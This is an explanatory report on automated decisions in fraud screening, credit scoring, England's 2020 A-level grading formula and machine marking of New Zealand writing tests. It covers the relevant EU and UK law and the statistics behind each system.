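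If each review took ten minutes, 255 reviewers could check all 10,699 stopped payments in one 420-minute day. A large bank could employ that many people, so it could review every stopped payment in time under the British rule. Under a ten-second limit, hiring more reviewers would hardly help, because each review would still take ten minutes.

The main British figures on fraud come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the banks' trade body. Criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, 4% more than the year before, in a record 4.06 million confirmed cases, according to Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026). Banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, according to a UK Finance director quoted in News in the Channel's *Security Experts Warn Rising Risk of AI-Powered Voice Fraud*. Dividing one total by the other would not give a success rate, because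 the losses include authorised fraud and the prevented total does not. The totals also leave out honest payments that banks stopped and accounts they froze by mistake, so they show the benefit of screening but not the harm to customers.

### How a lender makes and uses a credit score

A credit score is a number that predicts whether someone will repay. To build one, the developer searches the records of past borrowers for characteristics that distinguish those who fell seriously behind from the rest, such as missed payments, the amount already owed and the length of the credit history. Many scores use logistic regression, as Epic's first sepsis model did. Others use machine-learning methods such as decision trees, which the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives as an example in *What is ADM?* (ADM stands for automated decision-making).

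Lenders often convert the predicted odds of repayment into points. On one possible scale,

score = 600 + 20 × log₂(odds / 30)

A score of 600 means 30 people repay for each one who defaults, and every extra 20 points doubles that ratio. The chance of default is therefore 3.2% at 600 points, 0.8% at 640 and 11.8% at 560.

The lender then chooses a cut-off. If it earns £300 on each loan that the borrower repays and loses £4,000 on each default, it breaks even at a default risk of 7%, or about 577 points. Of 100 applicants who narrowly miss that cut-off, about 93 would have repaid. The lender cannot tell which 93. It learns from defaults when it has been too generous, but it never learns which rejected applicants it should have accepted.

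### Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" when these change their legal position or affect them to a similar degree. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) confirmed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that this right is a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains.

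An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

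The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that Article 22 covers. It also mentions fraud monitoring as a purpose for which EU or national law may authorise automated decisions. An EU bank that has ten seconds to accept or reject a payment may therefore have a legal basis for blocking it automatically, provided that a suitable law exists. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems used for credit scoring, but exempts those that detect financial fraud.

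### When the score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

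If that were right, Article 22 would have had a large gap, because neither SCHUFA nor the lender could have given OQ a full explanation. The lender, which had made the decision, generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, said it had decided nothing.

On 7 December 2023 the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on that score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that the word "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a score, that SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and that it significantly affected the applicant. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, SCHUFA had much of the real authority over the loan even though the lender had the formal authority.

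The ruling means that the duties under Article 22 fall on the agency as well as the lender, as the lawyer Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. An agency needs one of the three exceptions, and the contract exception is hard to rely on because the agency usually has no contract with the applicant. German law had rules on using credit scores, but the German court seriously doubted whether those rules could authorise SCHUFA to produce the scores.

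The result depends on how lenders behave. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU relied on the German court's description of that behaviour. A lender that really weighs the score against an applicant's income, savings and explanation of a past debt may not be drawing strongly on it. The same score could therefore be a decision when one bank uses it and only evidence when another does.

### What explanation a refused customer can demand

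In a second case, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. The little information she did receive suggested that her credit was very good.

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the Court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. One suitable method may be to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. On the scale above, a lender could tell someone with 570 points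 that they would have passed the 577 cut-off with one fewer missed payment.

Companies cannot refuse an explanation just by calling their method a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The ruling also prevents national laws from denying customers access to trade secrets as a general rule, as Austrian law did.

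This kind of explanation is most useful to someone whose record contains a mistake. A customer whose payment was wrongly recorded as missed can prove it and ask for a new score. If the record is correct, the explanation shows only that people with similar records often default, which the customer has no obvious way to dispute. Someone who would have repaid the loan may therefore understand the refusal and still not get the money.

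### The UK's new rules

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but replaced it on 5 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules do not apply to decisions made before that date. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

| | EU | UK since February 2026 |
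|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibition with three exceptions | Permission, with safeguards and two restrictions |
| Legal grounds | Necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or explicit consent | Any lawful basis except "recognised legitimate interests" |
| Sensitive data | Explicit consent or substantial public interest, with safeguards | Explicit consent, or substantial public interest where the decision is also necessary for a contract or has a basis in law |
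| Customer's rights | Human intervention, a chance to give a view and contest the decision, and an explanation of the logic | Information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a right to contest it |

"Recognised legitimate interests" is a new legal basis that lets organisations use personal data for certain purposes, including preventing crime, without weighing their interests against those of the person affected, as the law firm Wiggin explains in *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. A bank may be able to use it to screen payments for fraud, but not if the software alone then makes a significant decision. In that case the bank needs another basis, such as ordinary legitimate interests, which requires it to weigh its interests against the customer's.

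The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO expects a person to consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave most cases unchecked, and designing the system does not count as involvement. The draft sets no minimum time per case, but a reviewer given two minutes for an examination that takes 12 could hardly meet these conditions.

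According to the same guidance, freezing an account over suspected fraud can be a significant decision because it affects the customer's finances. If software freezes the account and staff review it only after a complaint, the freeze is solely automated. A bank could use the payment-delay rule to have a person review the case before it refuses the payment, although software would still have imposed the delay.

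In a draft assessment of the guidance's impact, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that human involvement is inconsistent across British organisations. Many employers described their recruitment tools as supporting human decisions when often nobody was meaningfully involved, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. That evidence concerns employers, but a lender has the same incentive to describe a score as advice. Ministers can also change the test, because the Act lets them specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful involvement.

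### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the change would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards and that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions (EDRi, 2026).

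Member states seemed reluctant to redesign Article 22, and their first compromise draft, from February 2026, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White's account, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, but not Article 22. As of late October, the European Parliament had not settled its own position, which it must do before the institutions can negotiate a final text. Until they agree on one, the existing Article 22 applies.

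Another proposed change could affect refused borrowers, who need access to their data to find out what went wrong. The Commission wanted to let companies turn down access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. The February draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would instead require a company to show that the person had an abusive intention, for example because they offered to drop the request in return for some benefit. That version is safer for a borrower who wants an explanation to help challenge a refusal.

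### The case for relaxing the rules, and the case against

Supporters of the Commission's change rightly point out that a strict reading of "necessary" would almost never let a lender use the contract exception, because a person could in principle assess almost any loan application. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises the member states' approach for moving too much from the law into its preamble and leaving regulators to interpret it, although regulators' strict readings were the reason for reform. A lender that cannot predict those readings may pay a clerk to sign whatever the software recommends, without protecting anyone.

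Allowing automated decisions with safeguards could also direct human attention to the customers who want it. Suppose a lender refuses 20,000 applications a year and 5% of those applicants contest the decision. Reviewing every refusal for 15 minutes would take 5,000 hours. Reviewing only the 1,000 contested refusals would take 250 hours, or the lender could use the full 5,000 hours and spend five on each.

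This works well only if the people wrongly refused are the ones who complain. If 2,000 of the refusals are mistakes and those applicants contest them at the same 5% rate as everyone else, reviewers will see 100 of the mistakes and miss 1,900. People who know they were treated unfairly may complain more often, but many applicants will not know that software made the decision or that its data were wrong. A prohibition does not depend on applicants finding out, because the lender must first justify automating the decision. Some opponents also hold that people have a moral right to a human decision, whatever the error rate.

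The case against relaxing human oversight is fairly strong in lending. There is usually time for a person to look at a doubtful application, so automating the decision mainly saves the lender money, and the lender rarely finds out which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Lenders could use software to approve clear cases and have people examine applicants near the cut-off, where the score is least useful for deciding whether to lend.

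The case for relaxing the requirement for human approval is stronger for payment blocks, especially where the law allows only ten seconds. Requiring a person to approve each block would let most of the stolen money through. The customer's main protection then has to be contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. This has to be fast, because a review two weeks later is of little use to someone whose rent was due on Friday. The UK's Act gives customers a right to human intervention but sets no deadline, though ministers can add one.

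## England's 2020 exam grades: ranking pupils by formula

In August 2020, about 275,000 pupils in England received A-level grades without sitting the exams, which the government had cancelled because of the pandemic. A levels are subject exams that pupils usually take at 18, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. Exam boards calculated the grades with a formula from the regulator, Ofqual, that combined each school's past results with its teachers' ranking of their current pupils. Unlike automated marking, the formula used nothing the pupils had written. The government abandoned the calculated grades four days after pupils received them.

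### Five months to replace the exams

On 18 March 2020 Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, cancelled that summer's GCSEs, which pupils take at 16, and A levels. Ofqual had advised that the best option was to hold the exams with social distancing. On 31 March Williamson directed Ofqual to standardise grades across schools and keep the distribution of grades similar to that of earlier years, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). A-level results were due on 13 August.

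Ofqual asked schools to judge which grade each pupil would most likely have got in each subject's exam, and to rank the pupils given the same grade in that subject. At least two teachers had to approve these judgements, and schools were not supposed to discuss them with pupils or parents. Schools submitted more than 5 million grades and ranks in early June.

### Why Ofqual did not accept the teachers' grades

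The teachers' grades were much higher than any recent year's results. The table compares them with the 2019 results and the grades the formula produced.

| A-level grades in England | A* | A or above | B or above | C or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 exams | 7.7% | 25.2% | 51.1% | 75.5% |
| 2020, teachers' grades | 13.9% | 37.7% | 64.9% | 87.0% |
| 2020, calculated grades | 8.9% | 27.6% | 53.8% | 78.0% |

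Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how their pupils would do on a good day, although they knew that every year some pupils have a bad day. Even a teacher with no such bias could give too many high grades by following the instructions. If ten pupils each have a 60% chance of a B and a 40% chance of a C, each pupil's most likely grade is a B, but only about six would get one in an exam.

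Ofqual had seen schools overestimate grades before. In 2011, schools' estimates would have given a C or above to 77% of the 332,300 pupils taking GCSE English with one exam board, but only 65% achieved it, a difference of about 40,000 pupils.

Higher grades for everyone might have been tolerable in a pandemic, but schools also differed in how generously they graded. They had closed before Ofqual could train teachers to use a common standard. A pupil with a cautious teacher could therefore lose a university place to an equally good pupil whose teacher was optimistic.

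Lowering every school's grades by the same amount would have fixed the national total but left this unfairness in place. Ofqual also considered predicting each pupil's grade from that pupil's earlier exam results. But GCSE results correlate with A-level results at only 0.57 to 0.71 (1 would be a perfect match), and Ofqual thought grading individuals this way could amount to profiling.

It chose a compromise in which statistics would determine how many of each grade a school received, and the teachers' ranking would determine which pupils received them. There was some evidence for trusting the ranking, because people are generally better at comparing two pupils than at judging one against an abstract standard. In recent studies, teachers' estimates correlated at 0.76 to 0.85 with pupils' later grades.

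### The formula

For each school and subject, the exam boards calculated

Pₖ = cₖ + r × (qₖ − pₖ)

The terms are:

- Pₖ is the share of this year's class that should get grade *k* or better.
- cₖ is the share of the school's past pupils who got grade *k* or better in the subject. For A levels, the boards used the previous three years.
- qₖ is the share of this year's class that would get grade *k* or better if they did as well as pupils nationally with similar GCSE results.
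- pₖ is the same national prediction for the school's past pupils.
- r is the share of pupils whose GCSE results the boards could find, either in this year's class or among past pupils, whichever is lower.

The national predictions came from dividing past pupils into ten bands by their average GCSE grade and counting the grades each band got in the subject. In Ofqual's illustration, 78.6% of pupils in the top band got an A or better, compared with 6.7% in the fifth band.

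The difference between qₖ and pₖ shows whether this year's class had a stronger or weaker academic record than earlier classes. If the records were equally good, the school's past results carried over unchanged. They also carried over if the boards could not find any GCSE results, because *r* was then zero.

### From a school's history to a pupil's grade

Ofqual's example is a school with 89 past pupils and a current class of 35. The boards could find GCSE results for about 96% of the past pupils and for 31 of the current 35, so *r* is 31/35, or 0.89. For a B or better, the formula gives 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%.

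| Grade | Past pupils with this grade or better (c) | National prediction, past pupils (p) | National prediction, this class (q) | Result (P) | Ranks that get this grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6.7% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 7.9% | 1–3 |
| A | 19.1% | 18.8% | 22.5% | 22.4% | 4–8 |
| B | 42.7% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 47.5% | 9–17 |
| C | 74.2% | 62.6% | 68.1% | 79.1% | 18–28 |
| D | 88.8% | 84.1% | 88.0% | 92.3% | 29–32 |
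| E | 95.5% | 95.9% | 97.5% | 96.9% | 33–34 |
| U (fail) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 35 |

(Ofqual's own result for an A is 22.7%, apparently because of a copying slip, but the same eight pupils get an A or better.)

The last column is calculated by giving a pupil with rank ρ in a class of *n* the highest grade for which (ρ − 0.5)/n is no more than Pₖ. For the 17th pupil this fraction is 16.5/35, or 47.1%, just under the 47.5% limit for a B. The 18th pupil is at 50% and gets a C.

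This calculation doesn't use the teachers' own grades. Even if the teachers had expected all 35 pupils to pass, the pupil ranked last would still have failed, because four of the school's 89 past pupils had failed and this year's class was only slightly stronger on paper.

Exam boards then adjusted the grades to fit a national prediction for each subject. To find out which pupils were closest to a boundary, they gave everyone an artificial mark:

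X = 100 × (k + (Pₖ − (ρ − 0.5)/n) / (Pₖ − Pₖ₊₁))

Here *k* is the pupil's provisional grade as a number, from 0 for a U to 6 for an A*, and Pₖ₊₁ is the result for the next grade up. Grade B starts at 400 marks. The 17th pupil in the example has about 401 marks and the 18th about 392. If the boards had needed to raise the national B boundary to 405, the 17th pupil would have dropped to a C because of results at other schools.

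### The best pupil at a weak school

The formula was most likely to misgrade pupils who were very different from their school's past pupils. In an invented example, a class of 20 is at a school where nobody has got an A or A* in three years. All the past pupils and 19 of the current ones are in the fifth GCSE band. The other pupil is in the top band, and the teacher ranks that pupil first and expects an A*.

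In Ofqual's illustration, 36.1% of pupils in the top band got an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth band. In a class of 20, the exceptional pupil therefore raises the predicted share of A*s by (36.1 − 0.5)/20, or 1.8 percentage points. This is below the top-ranked pupil's position of 0.5/20, or 2.5%, so the school gets no A*. The same calculation for an A gives 3.6%, which is above 2.5%, so the pupil gets an A.

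An A is a reasonable guess for this pupil. But in a normal year, pupils with the same GCSE results had a better than one-in-three chance of an A*, while this pupil had almost no chance, however good their work was. This pupil could have got an A* only if the national boundary for it had fallen by about 40 marks out of 100. At a school with many past A*s, the top-ranked pupil would have got one easily.

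### Small classes kept their teachers' grades

A school's past results are a poor guide when they come from very few pupils, so Ofqual made an exception for small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either number is low:

size = 2 / (1/pupils this year + 1/past pupils)

Pupils kept their teachers' grades if the size was below 5, and only the formula applied if it was above 15. In between, the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − size)/10. For example, a class of 8 with 24 past pupils has a size of 12, so the teachers' grades counted for 30% of the school's distribution and the formula for 70%. Schools with no past results in a subject also kept their teachers' grades.

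The exception was statistically sensible but favoured pupils in small classes, because teachers' grades were usually higher than the formula's. Ofqual could have lowered grades in larger classes to compensate, but decided this would be unfair to those pupils and let grades rise nationally instead. In an earlier simulation, it had estimated that the exception would raise the share of A-level grades at A or above by about 0.9 percentage points.

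In 2020, 69% of the schools and colleges offering A-level music had a class small enough for a full exemption, compared with 8% of those offering psychology. The share of grades at A or above rose by 16.5 percentage points in music and 0.5 in psychology.

They are also more common at private schools. The table is based on Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Its last column shows pupils' grades after the government reversed its decision.

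| Type of school | Entries fully exempt from the formula | Grades lowered | A or above, 2019 | A or above, calculated 2020 | A or above, final 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) | 8.3% | 33.8% | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Academies (state-funded, outside council control) | 4.4% | 39.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% |
| State comprehensives | 5.4% | 41.2% | 19.5% | 22.1% | 32.7% |
| Further education colleges | 5.9% | 45.6% | 12.3% | 13.7% | 23.9% |
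| Sixth-form colleges | 0.6% | 39.8% | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |

Under the formula, the share of top grades rose by 5.4 percentage points at independent schools and hardly at all at sixth-form colleges, which are large state colleges for pupils over 16. Ofqual attributed the differences between types of school mainly to small classes. Full exemptions cannot explain all of the rise at independent schools. In their fully exempt classes, 59.7% of grades were A or above. If that share would otherwise have matched the 2019 rate of 43.3%, full exemptions added about 1.4 points to the overall rise. Partly exempt classes presumably account for much of the rest.

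### How accurate the grades were

Ofqual had no 2020 exam results to check the grades against, so it tested its methods by using earlier data to predict the 2019 results. It reported that in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result.

That figure leaves out schools with fewer than ten pupils in the subject. With all schools included, 41 of the 55 subjects are above 90% in Ofqual's data. There is a case for leaving small classes out, because many of them would in practice depend on teachers' grades rather than the formula, and Ofqual had no comparable way to test those grades.

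"Within one grade" is also an easy target. Predicting a B for every A level in England in 2019 would have been accurate to within one grade about 68% of the time. University offers usually specify exact grades, so a pupil who needs an A can miss an offer because of a B that this measure counts as accurate.

The formula predicted the exact grade for 68% of pupils in history, 65% in biology, 61% in mathematics, 50% in French and 27% in Italian. Many pupils take three A levels. If the formula has a 60% chance of predicting each grade correctly and its errors are independent, the chance that all three grades are correct is 22%.

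Ofqual pointed out that ordinary exams are unreliable too. It found that these rates were in a similar range to the chance that an examiner's marking leads to the same grade as a senior examiner's. The 2019 grades themselves contained marking errors, so it is fair not to expect a perfect match. But in a normal year a pupil who suspects a marking error can have the paper checked, which was impossible in 2020 because there were no papers.

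A bigger weakness was that Ofqual's tests used pupils' actual exam marks to rank them, because it had no teachers' rankings from 2019. The tests therefore show how well the formula would work if every teacher ranked every pupil correctly. Teachers could not do that, especially when they had to rank pupils of almost equal ability or compare pupils from different teaching groups. Ofqual acknowledged that its accuracy figures assumed correct rankings, but the summary of its report leaves this out.

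Ofqual tested 11 methods and chose one that was slightly less accurate than the best. A variant that gave less weight to a school's past results when few of its past pupils had taken the subject was more accurate in all eight subjects in the main comparison, by up to 1.7 percentage points. Ofqual preferred the simpler version partly because its errors were less closely related to the social make-up of schools. This choice was defensible because the difference in accuracy was small.

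### The dispute over bias

Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. It compared results for groups of pupils, such as those from poorer families, and found that each group's results had changed since 2019 by about as much as they had between 2018 and 2019. It had also checked whether the formula predicted too many or too few good grades for schools with particular kinds of pupils, and found mostly very small effects. In the largest, for GCSE history, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of White pupils eligible for free school meals went with an over-prediction of 1.6 points, which favoured those schools.

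The opposition Labour Party argued that grades based on a school's past results were bound to disadvantage some groups. Other critics pointed to large state colleges with open admissions, where many pupils were poor or from ethnic minorities and few classes were small enough to be exempt from the formula.

The two sides were mostly measuring different things. Ofqual tested whether the process had widened existing gaps between groups, and the results are reasonable evidence that it did not widen them by much. They could not show that individual pupils got the right grades. In A-level biology, the predictions were less accurate for schools with weaker past results. Ofqual replied that this did not disadvantage those schools, because the errors were not biased in either direction. That is true of a school's average, where errors in opposite directions cancel out, but the individual pupils affected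 still get the wrong grades.

The figures for types of school are harder for Ofqual to dismiss, because the unequal effect of the small-class rule was foreseeable. Ofqual knew that teachers' grades tended to be generous and that some subjects had far more small classes than others. It accepted the effect because it had no reliable way to standardise very small classes. A more basic objection is that it is unfair to judge individuals by group data, even if the averages are right.

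### Results day and the reversal

Scotland had a similar system and released its results first, on 4 August. The Scottish exam authority had lowered about a quarter of grades. After a week of protests, the Scottish government restored the teachers' estimates.

On 12 August, the day before A-level results came out in England, Williamson promised a "triple lock". Pupils could accept the calculated grade, sit an exam in the autumn, or appeal for a valid mock exam result instead, though nobody had yet defined what counted as valid.

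The calculated grades were lower than the teachers' grades for 39.1% of entries and higher for 2.2%. Most reductions were by one grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more. Around two-thirds of A-level pupils had at least one grade lowered.

In 2019, 79% of university entrants missed their predicted grades. Those pupils had sat exams, but in 2020 a pupil could lose a university place because of how earlier pupils at the same school had done. Pupils protested, and several pupils and campaign groups began legal action. Lord Falconer, a Labour peer and lawyer, argued that the formula broke the law that set Ofqual's objectives, because grades are supposed to reliably indicate a pupil's knowledge and skills.

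On 15 August Williamson ruled out a reversal. That day Ofqual published eight conditions for appeals based on mock exams. The conditions did not match what Williamson had promised, and Ofqual suspended them within hours. On 17 August Ofqual and Williamson gave way and agreed that pupils would get the teacher's grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher. GCSE results followed on 20 August under the same rule.

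According to Ofqual, 97.8% of final A-level grades matched the teachers' grades. The share of grades at A or above rose by 12.9 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2.4 points under the formula. About 15,000 pupils whose first-choice university had turned them down now met its conditions. Some universities had more qualified applicants than places, and Durham offered money and a choice of accommodation to those willing to wait a year. Hundreds of thousands of pupils with vocational qualifications had to wait for revised or delayed results.

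The switch to teachers' grades did not reduce independent schools' advantage at the top grades, although people had objected to the formula because it favoured those schools. The gap between independent schools and sixth-form colleges in the share of grades at A or above was about 21 percentage points in 2019, 27 under the formula and 29 in the final results. The gap grew partly because independent schools have more pupils close to an A. At grade C or above, further education colleges gained about twice as much as independent schools.

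### Who resigned and who stayed

Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, resigned on 25 August. Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education, stood down three days later. Williamson kept his job, and critics accused the government of making officials take the blame for ministers' decisions.

On 2 September Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, apologised to pupils, parents and teachers before a committee of MPs. He also told the MPs that Williamson had decided to cancel the exams and later to withdraw the process for challenging A-level grades. Boris Johnson, the prime minister in 2020, told the UK's Covid inquiry in October 2025 that the government had used the "wrong initial model" and that he had considered sacking Williamson.

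The Guardian reported that the exam board OCR had warned Williamson that the formula was producing some rogue results. Ofqual assured him that appeals would correct the few that arose. OCR replied that there were more than a few and that they followed a pattern, appearing, for example, where a strong group of pupils came after a weak one.

### How far time pressure explains the choice

Time pressure explains why Ofqual used some kind of formula. Exam boards had about two months between receiving teachers' grades and issuing A-level results, and they had about 718,000 A-level entries and 4.8 million GCSE entries to process. Nobody could have examined all of them properly in that time.

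But this does not explain why nobody examined the most doubtful cases, because the boards had enough time to review the A-level pupils with the most to lose. The formula lowered 25,000 A-level results by two or more grades. If each review took 15 minutes, 45 people working seven hours a day could have checked them all within four weeks. Checking every lowered A-level grade in that time would have taken about 500 people. Reviewers could have looked at coursework, mock exams and earlier results, though the evidence would have varied from school to school. GCSEs would have been much harder to cover.

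Williamson's instruction to keep the distribution of grades similar to earlier years was probably a bigger obstacle, since every grade a reviewer restored would have raised the national total. But restoring half of the 25,000 would have changed fewer than 2% of A-level grades, and Ofqual had already let the total rise because of small classes.

Ofqual also had time to get more outside criticism. It consulted a panel of statistical and assessment experts and received more than 12,500 responses to its first public consultation. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help but withdrew after seeing the non-disclosure agreement its experts would have had to sign. The society said Ofqual was unwilling to discuss the terms and took 55 days to reply, more than a third of the time between the cancellation of exams and results day.

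Ofqual announced in May how many years of past results it would use, but it published the full details of the model only on 13 August, when pupils already had their grades. Earlier publication would have let outsiders test the formula on invented schools and find the problem with exceptional pupils. It might also have started the protests earlier, while there was still time to change the method.

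By results day, pupils were under the most time pressure. University courses began within weeks, and an autumn exam would come too late for most places that year. Ofqual was relying on appeals to correct the formula's mistakes, but two days after results day it still had not settled the rules for appeals.

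## Machine marking of writing tests in New Zealand and Massachusetts

Automated text scoring software marks writing by predicting the score a human marker would give. Education authorities adopt it because a large writing test produces more scripts than the available markers can read quickly. People mark about a third of the scripts in New Zealand, and in Massachusetts they check a tenth of the essays from most year groups.

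### 186 markers and 152,200 assessments

New Zealand's main school qualification, the NCEA, has literacy and numeracy requirements that pupils can meet through tests held twice a year. In September 2024 pupils completed more than 152,200 of these tests, and the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) had 186 contracted markers, according to RNZ's *NZQA to trial computer-marking for online writing exams* (2024). That is about 820 tests per marker, although computers already marked the multiple-choice reading tests.

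Schools had told the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) that slow writing test results left them less time to help pupils before their next attempt, according to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*. After a trial on 35,000 pieces of writing, NZQA introduced automated scoring in May 2025. Results that year arrived 3.5 to 4.5 weeks sooner than in 2024, although NZQA had also improved other parts of the process.

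### How the software learns to mark

Each pupil writes two pieces, one of about 150 words and one of 250 to 300. Each piece gets a score out of 16, made up of 0 to 4 points each for accuracy (such as grammar and spelling), content, language and structure.

Developers start with scripts that trained people have marked. The software learns which characteristics of a text go with which scores, and the developers then test it on other marked scripts. For each criterion, New Zealand's current model produces a number such as 2.63, which rounds to 3.

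Software trained this way copies its markers' habits, including any bad ones. It also has few examples of rare scores to learn from. Few scripts get a 1 or a 4, so when NZQA retrains its model, it uses 80% of the human-marked scripts from the top and bottom of the range and 30% of those from the middle.

### Which scripts people still mark

About 55,000 pupils submitted writing in May 2025. According to NZQA, 43 experienced markers marked the responses of 20,128 of them, or just over 36%. That was an average of about 470 pupils per marker, compared with nearly 1,300 if they had marked everyone. The markers did not see the software's scores.

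NZQA sent human markers the scripts near the pass mark, where the software was less accurate and a small error could change the result. It also sent them any script the software had flagged as uncertain, for example because it was very short or repetitive. If either of a pupil's two pieces met one of these criteria, people marked both.

In May 2026 NZQA selected about 16,500 scripts, or 30%. About 10,000 were near the pass mark, about 5,500 were flagged for low confidence or a safety concern, and up to 1,000 had very low or very high scores.

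This is a sensible use of limited review capacity, because a one-point error matters much more at the pass mark than far above it. Its weakness is that probably nobody will read a script that the software scores wrongly but with high confidence and far from the pass mark.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

When most pupils get the same score, a marking system can't be judged well by how often its scores match human scores. For the content criterion in one of the May 2026 tasks, human markers gave 6,724 of 8,686 scripts a 3. A program that gave every script a 3 would have matched them 77% of the time and been within one point 95% of the time. The real model matched them 83% of the time.

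Researchers therefore use quadratic weighted kappa, a form of the weighted kappa in the Greek triage study:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the two sets of scores) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Squaring makes a two-point gap count four times as much as a one-point gap. Pairing every score from one marker with every score from the other gives the gap expected by chance.

Suppose a person gives four scripts scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a machine gives them 2, 2, 3 and 3. The gaps are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the average squared gap is 0.5. Pairing each of the person's scores with each of the machine's gives 16 pairs, with an average squared gap of 1.5, so kappa is 1 − 0.5/1.5, or 0.67. If the machine had given every script a 3, both averages would be 1.5 and kappa would be zero.

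Testing organisations generally accept values above 0.70 and regard values above 0.80 as strong, according to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026). Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026) point out in *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance* that two human markers typically reach only about 0.6 on a single criterion.

### The August 2026 review

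NZQA used a commercial model for live marking in 2025 and switched to its own in May 2026. It commissioned the New Zealand Council for Educational Research to review the new model. *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) compared the new model's scores with those of the blind markers on 32,406 pieces of writing.

| May 2026 | Single criterion (0–4) | Total for a piece (0–16) |
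|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 79.6% | 40.1% |
| Within one point | 99.8% | 84.5% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.763 | 0.872 |

A low rate of exact matches on totals is expected when four scores are added. If the model has a 79.6% chance of matching on each criterion and its errors are independent, it will match on all four 40% of the time. Kappa is higher for totals because a one-point error matters less on a 16-point scale.

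Large errors were rare. The model and the marker differed by two or more points on a criterion in about 0.2% of comparisons. The model's totals were slightly lower than the marker's, by 0.29 points on average.

The model's scores for separate criteria are less informative than they look. Human markers' scores for content, language and structure correlated with one another at 0.61 to 0.63, but the model's correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. A pupil with good ideas and a muddled structure is therefore likely to get similar scores for both, which gives a teacher little idea of what to work on.

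Dong and Darr found no substantial extra bias by gender, ethnicity or schools' socioeconomic level. The socioeconomic evidence needs checking, because the review gives exact-match rates of 70% to 74% for all three socioeconomic groups, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 79.6%. The group rates may come from the previous round, when the overall rate was 72.7%.

NZQA's new model seems better than the commercial one. In May 2025 the commercial model's live scores matched the markers' on 64.9% of criteria. Dong and colleagues tested NZQA's model on scripts from the same round, and it matched on 79.7%, although they had merged scores of 0 and 1, which raises agreement a little.

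### Why these samples do not describe all scripts

All these figures come from scripts that NZQA had chosen because they were uncertain, extreme or close to the pass mark. Dong and Darr warn against treating the figures as estimates for all scripts. The model may well do better on the easier scripts that people did not mark, but there are no human scores to show how often it is wrong about those scripts despite high confidence. Kappa also depends on how widely the scores are spread, so adding very weak scripts can raise it even if the model marks no better.

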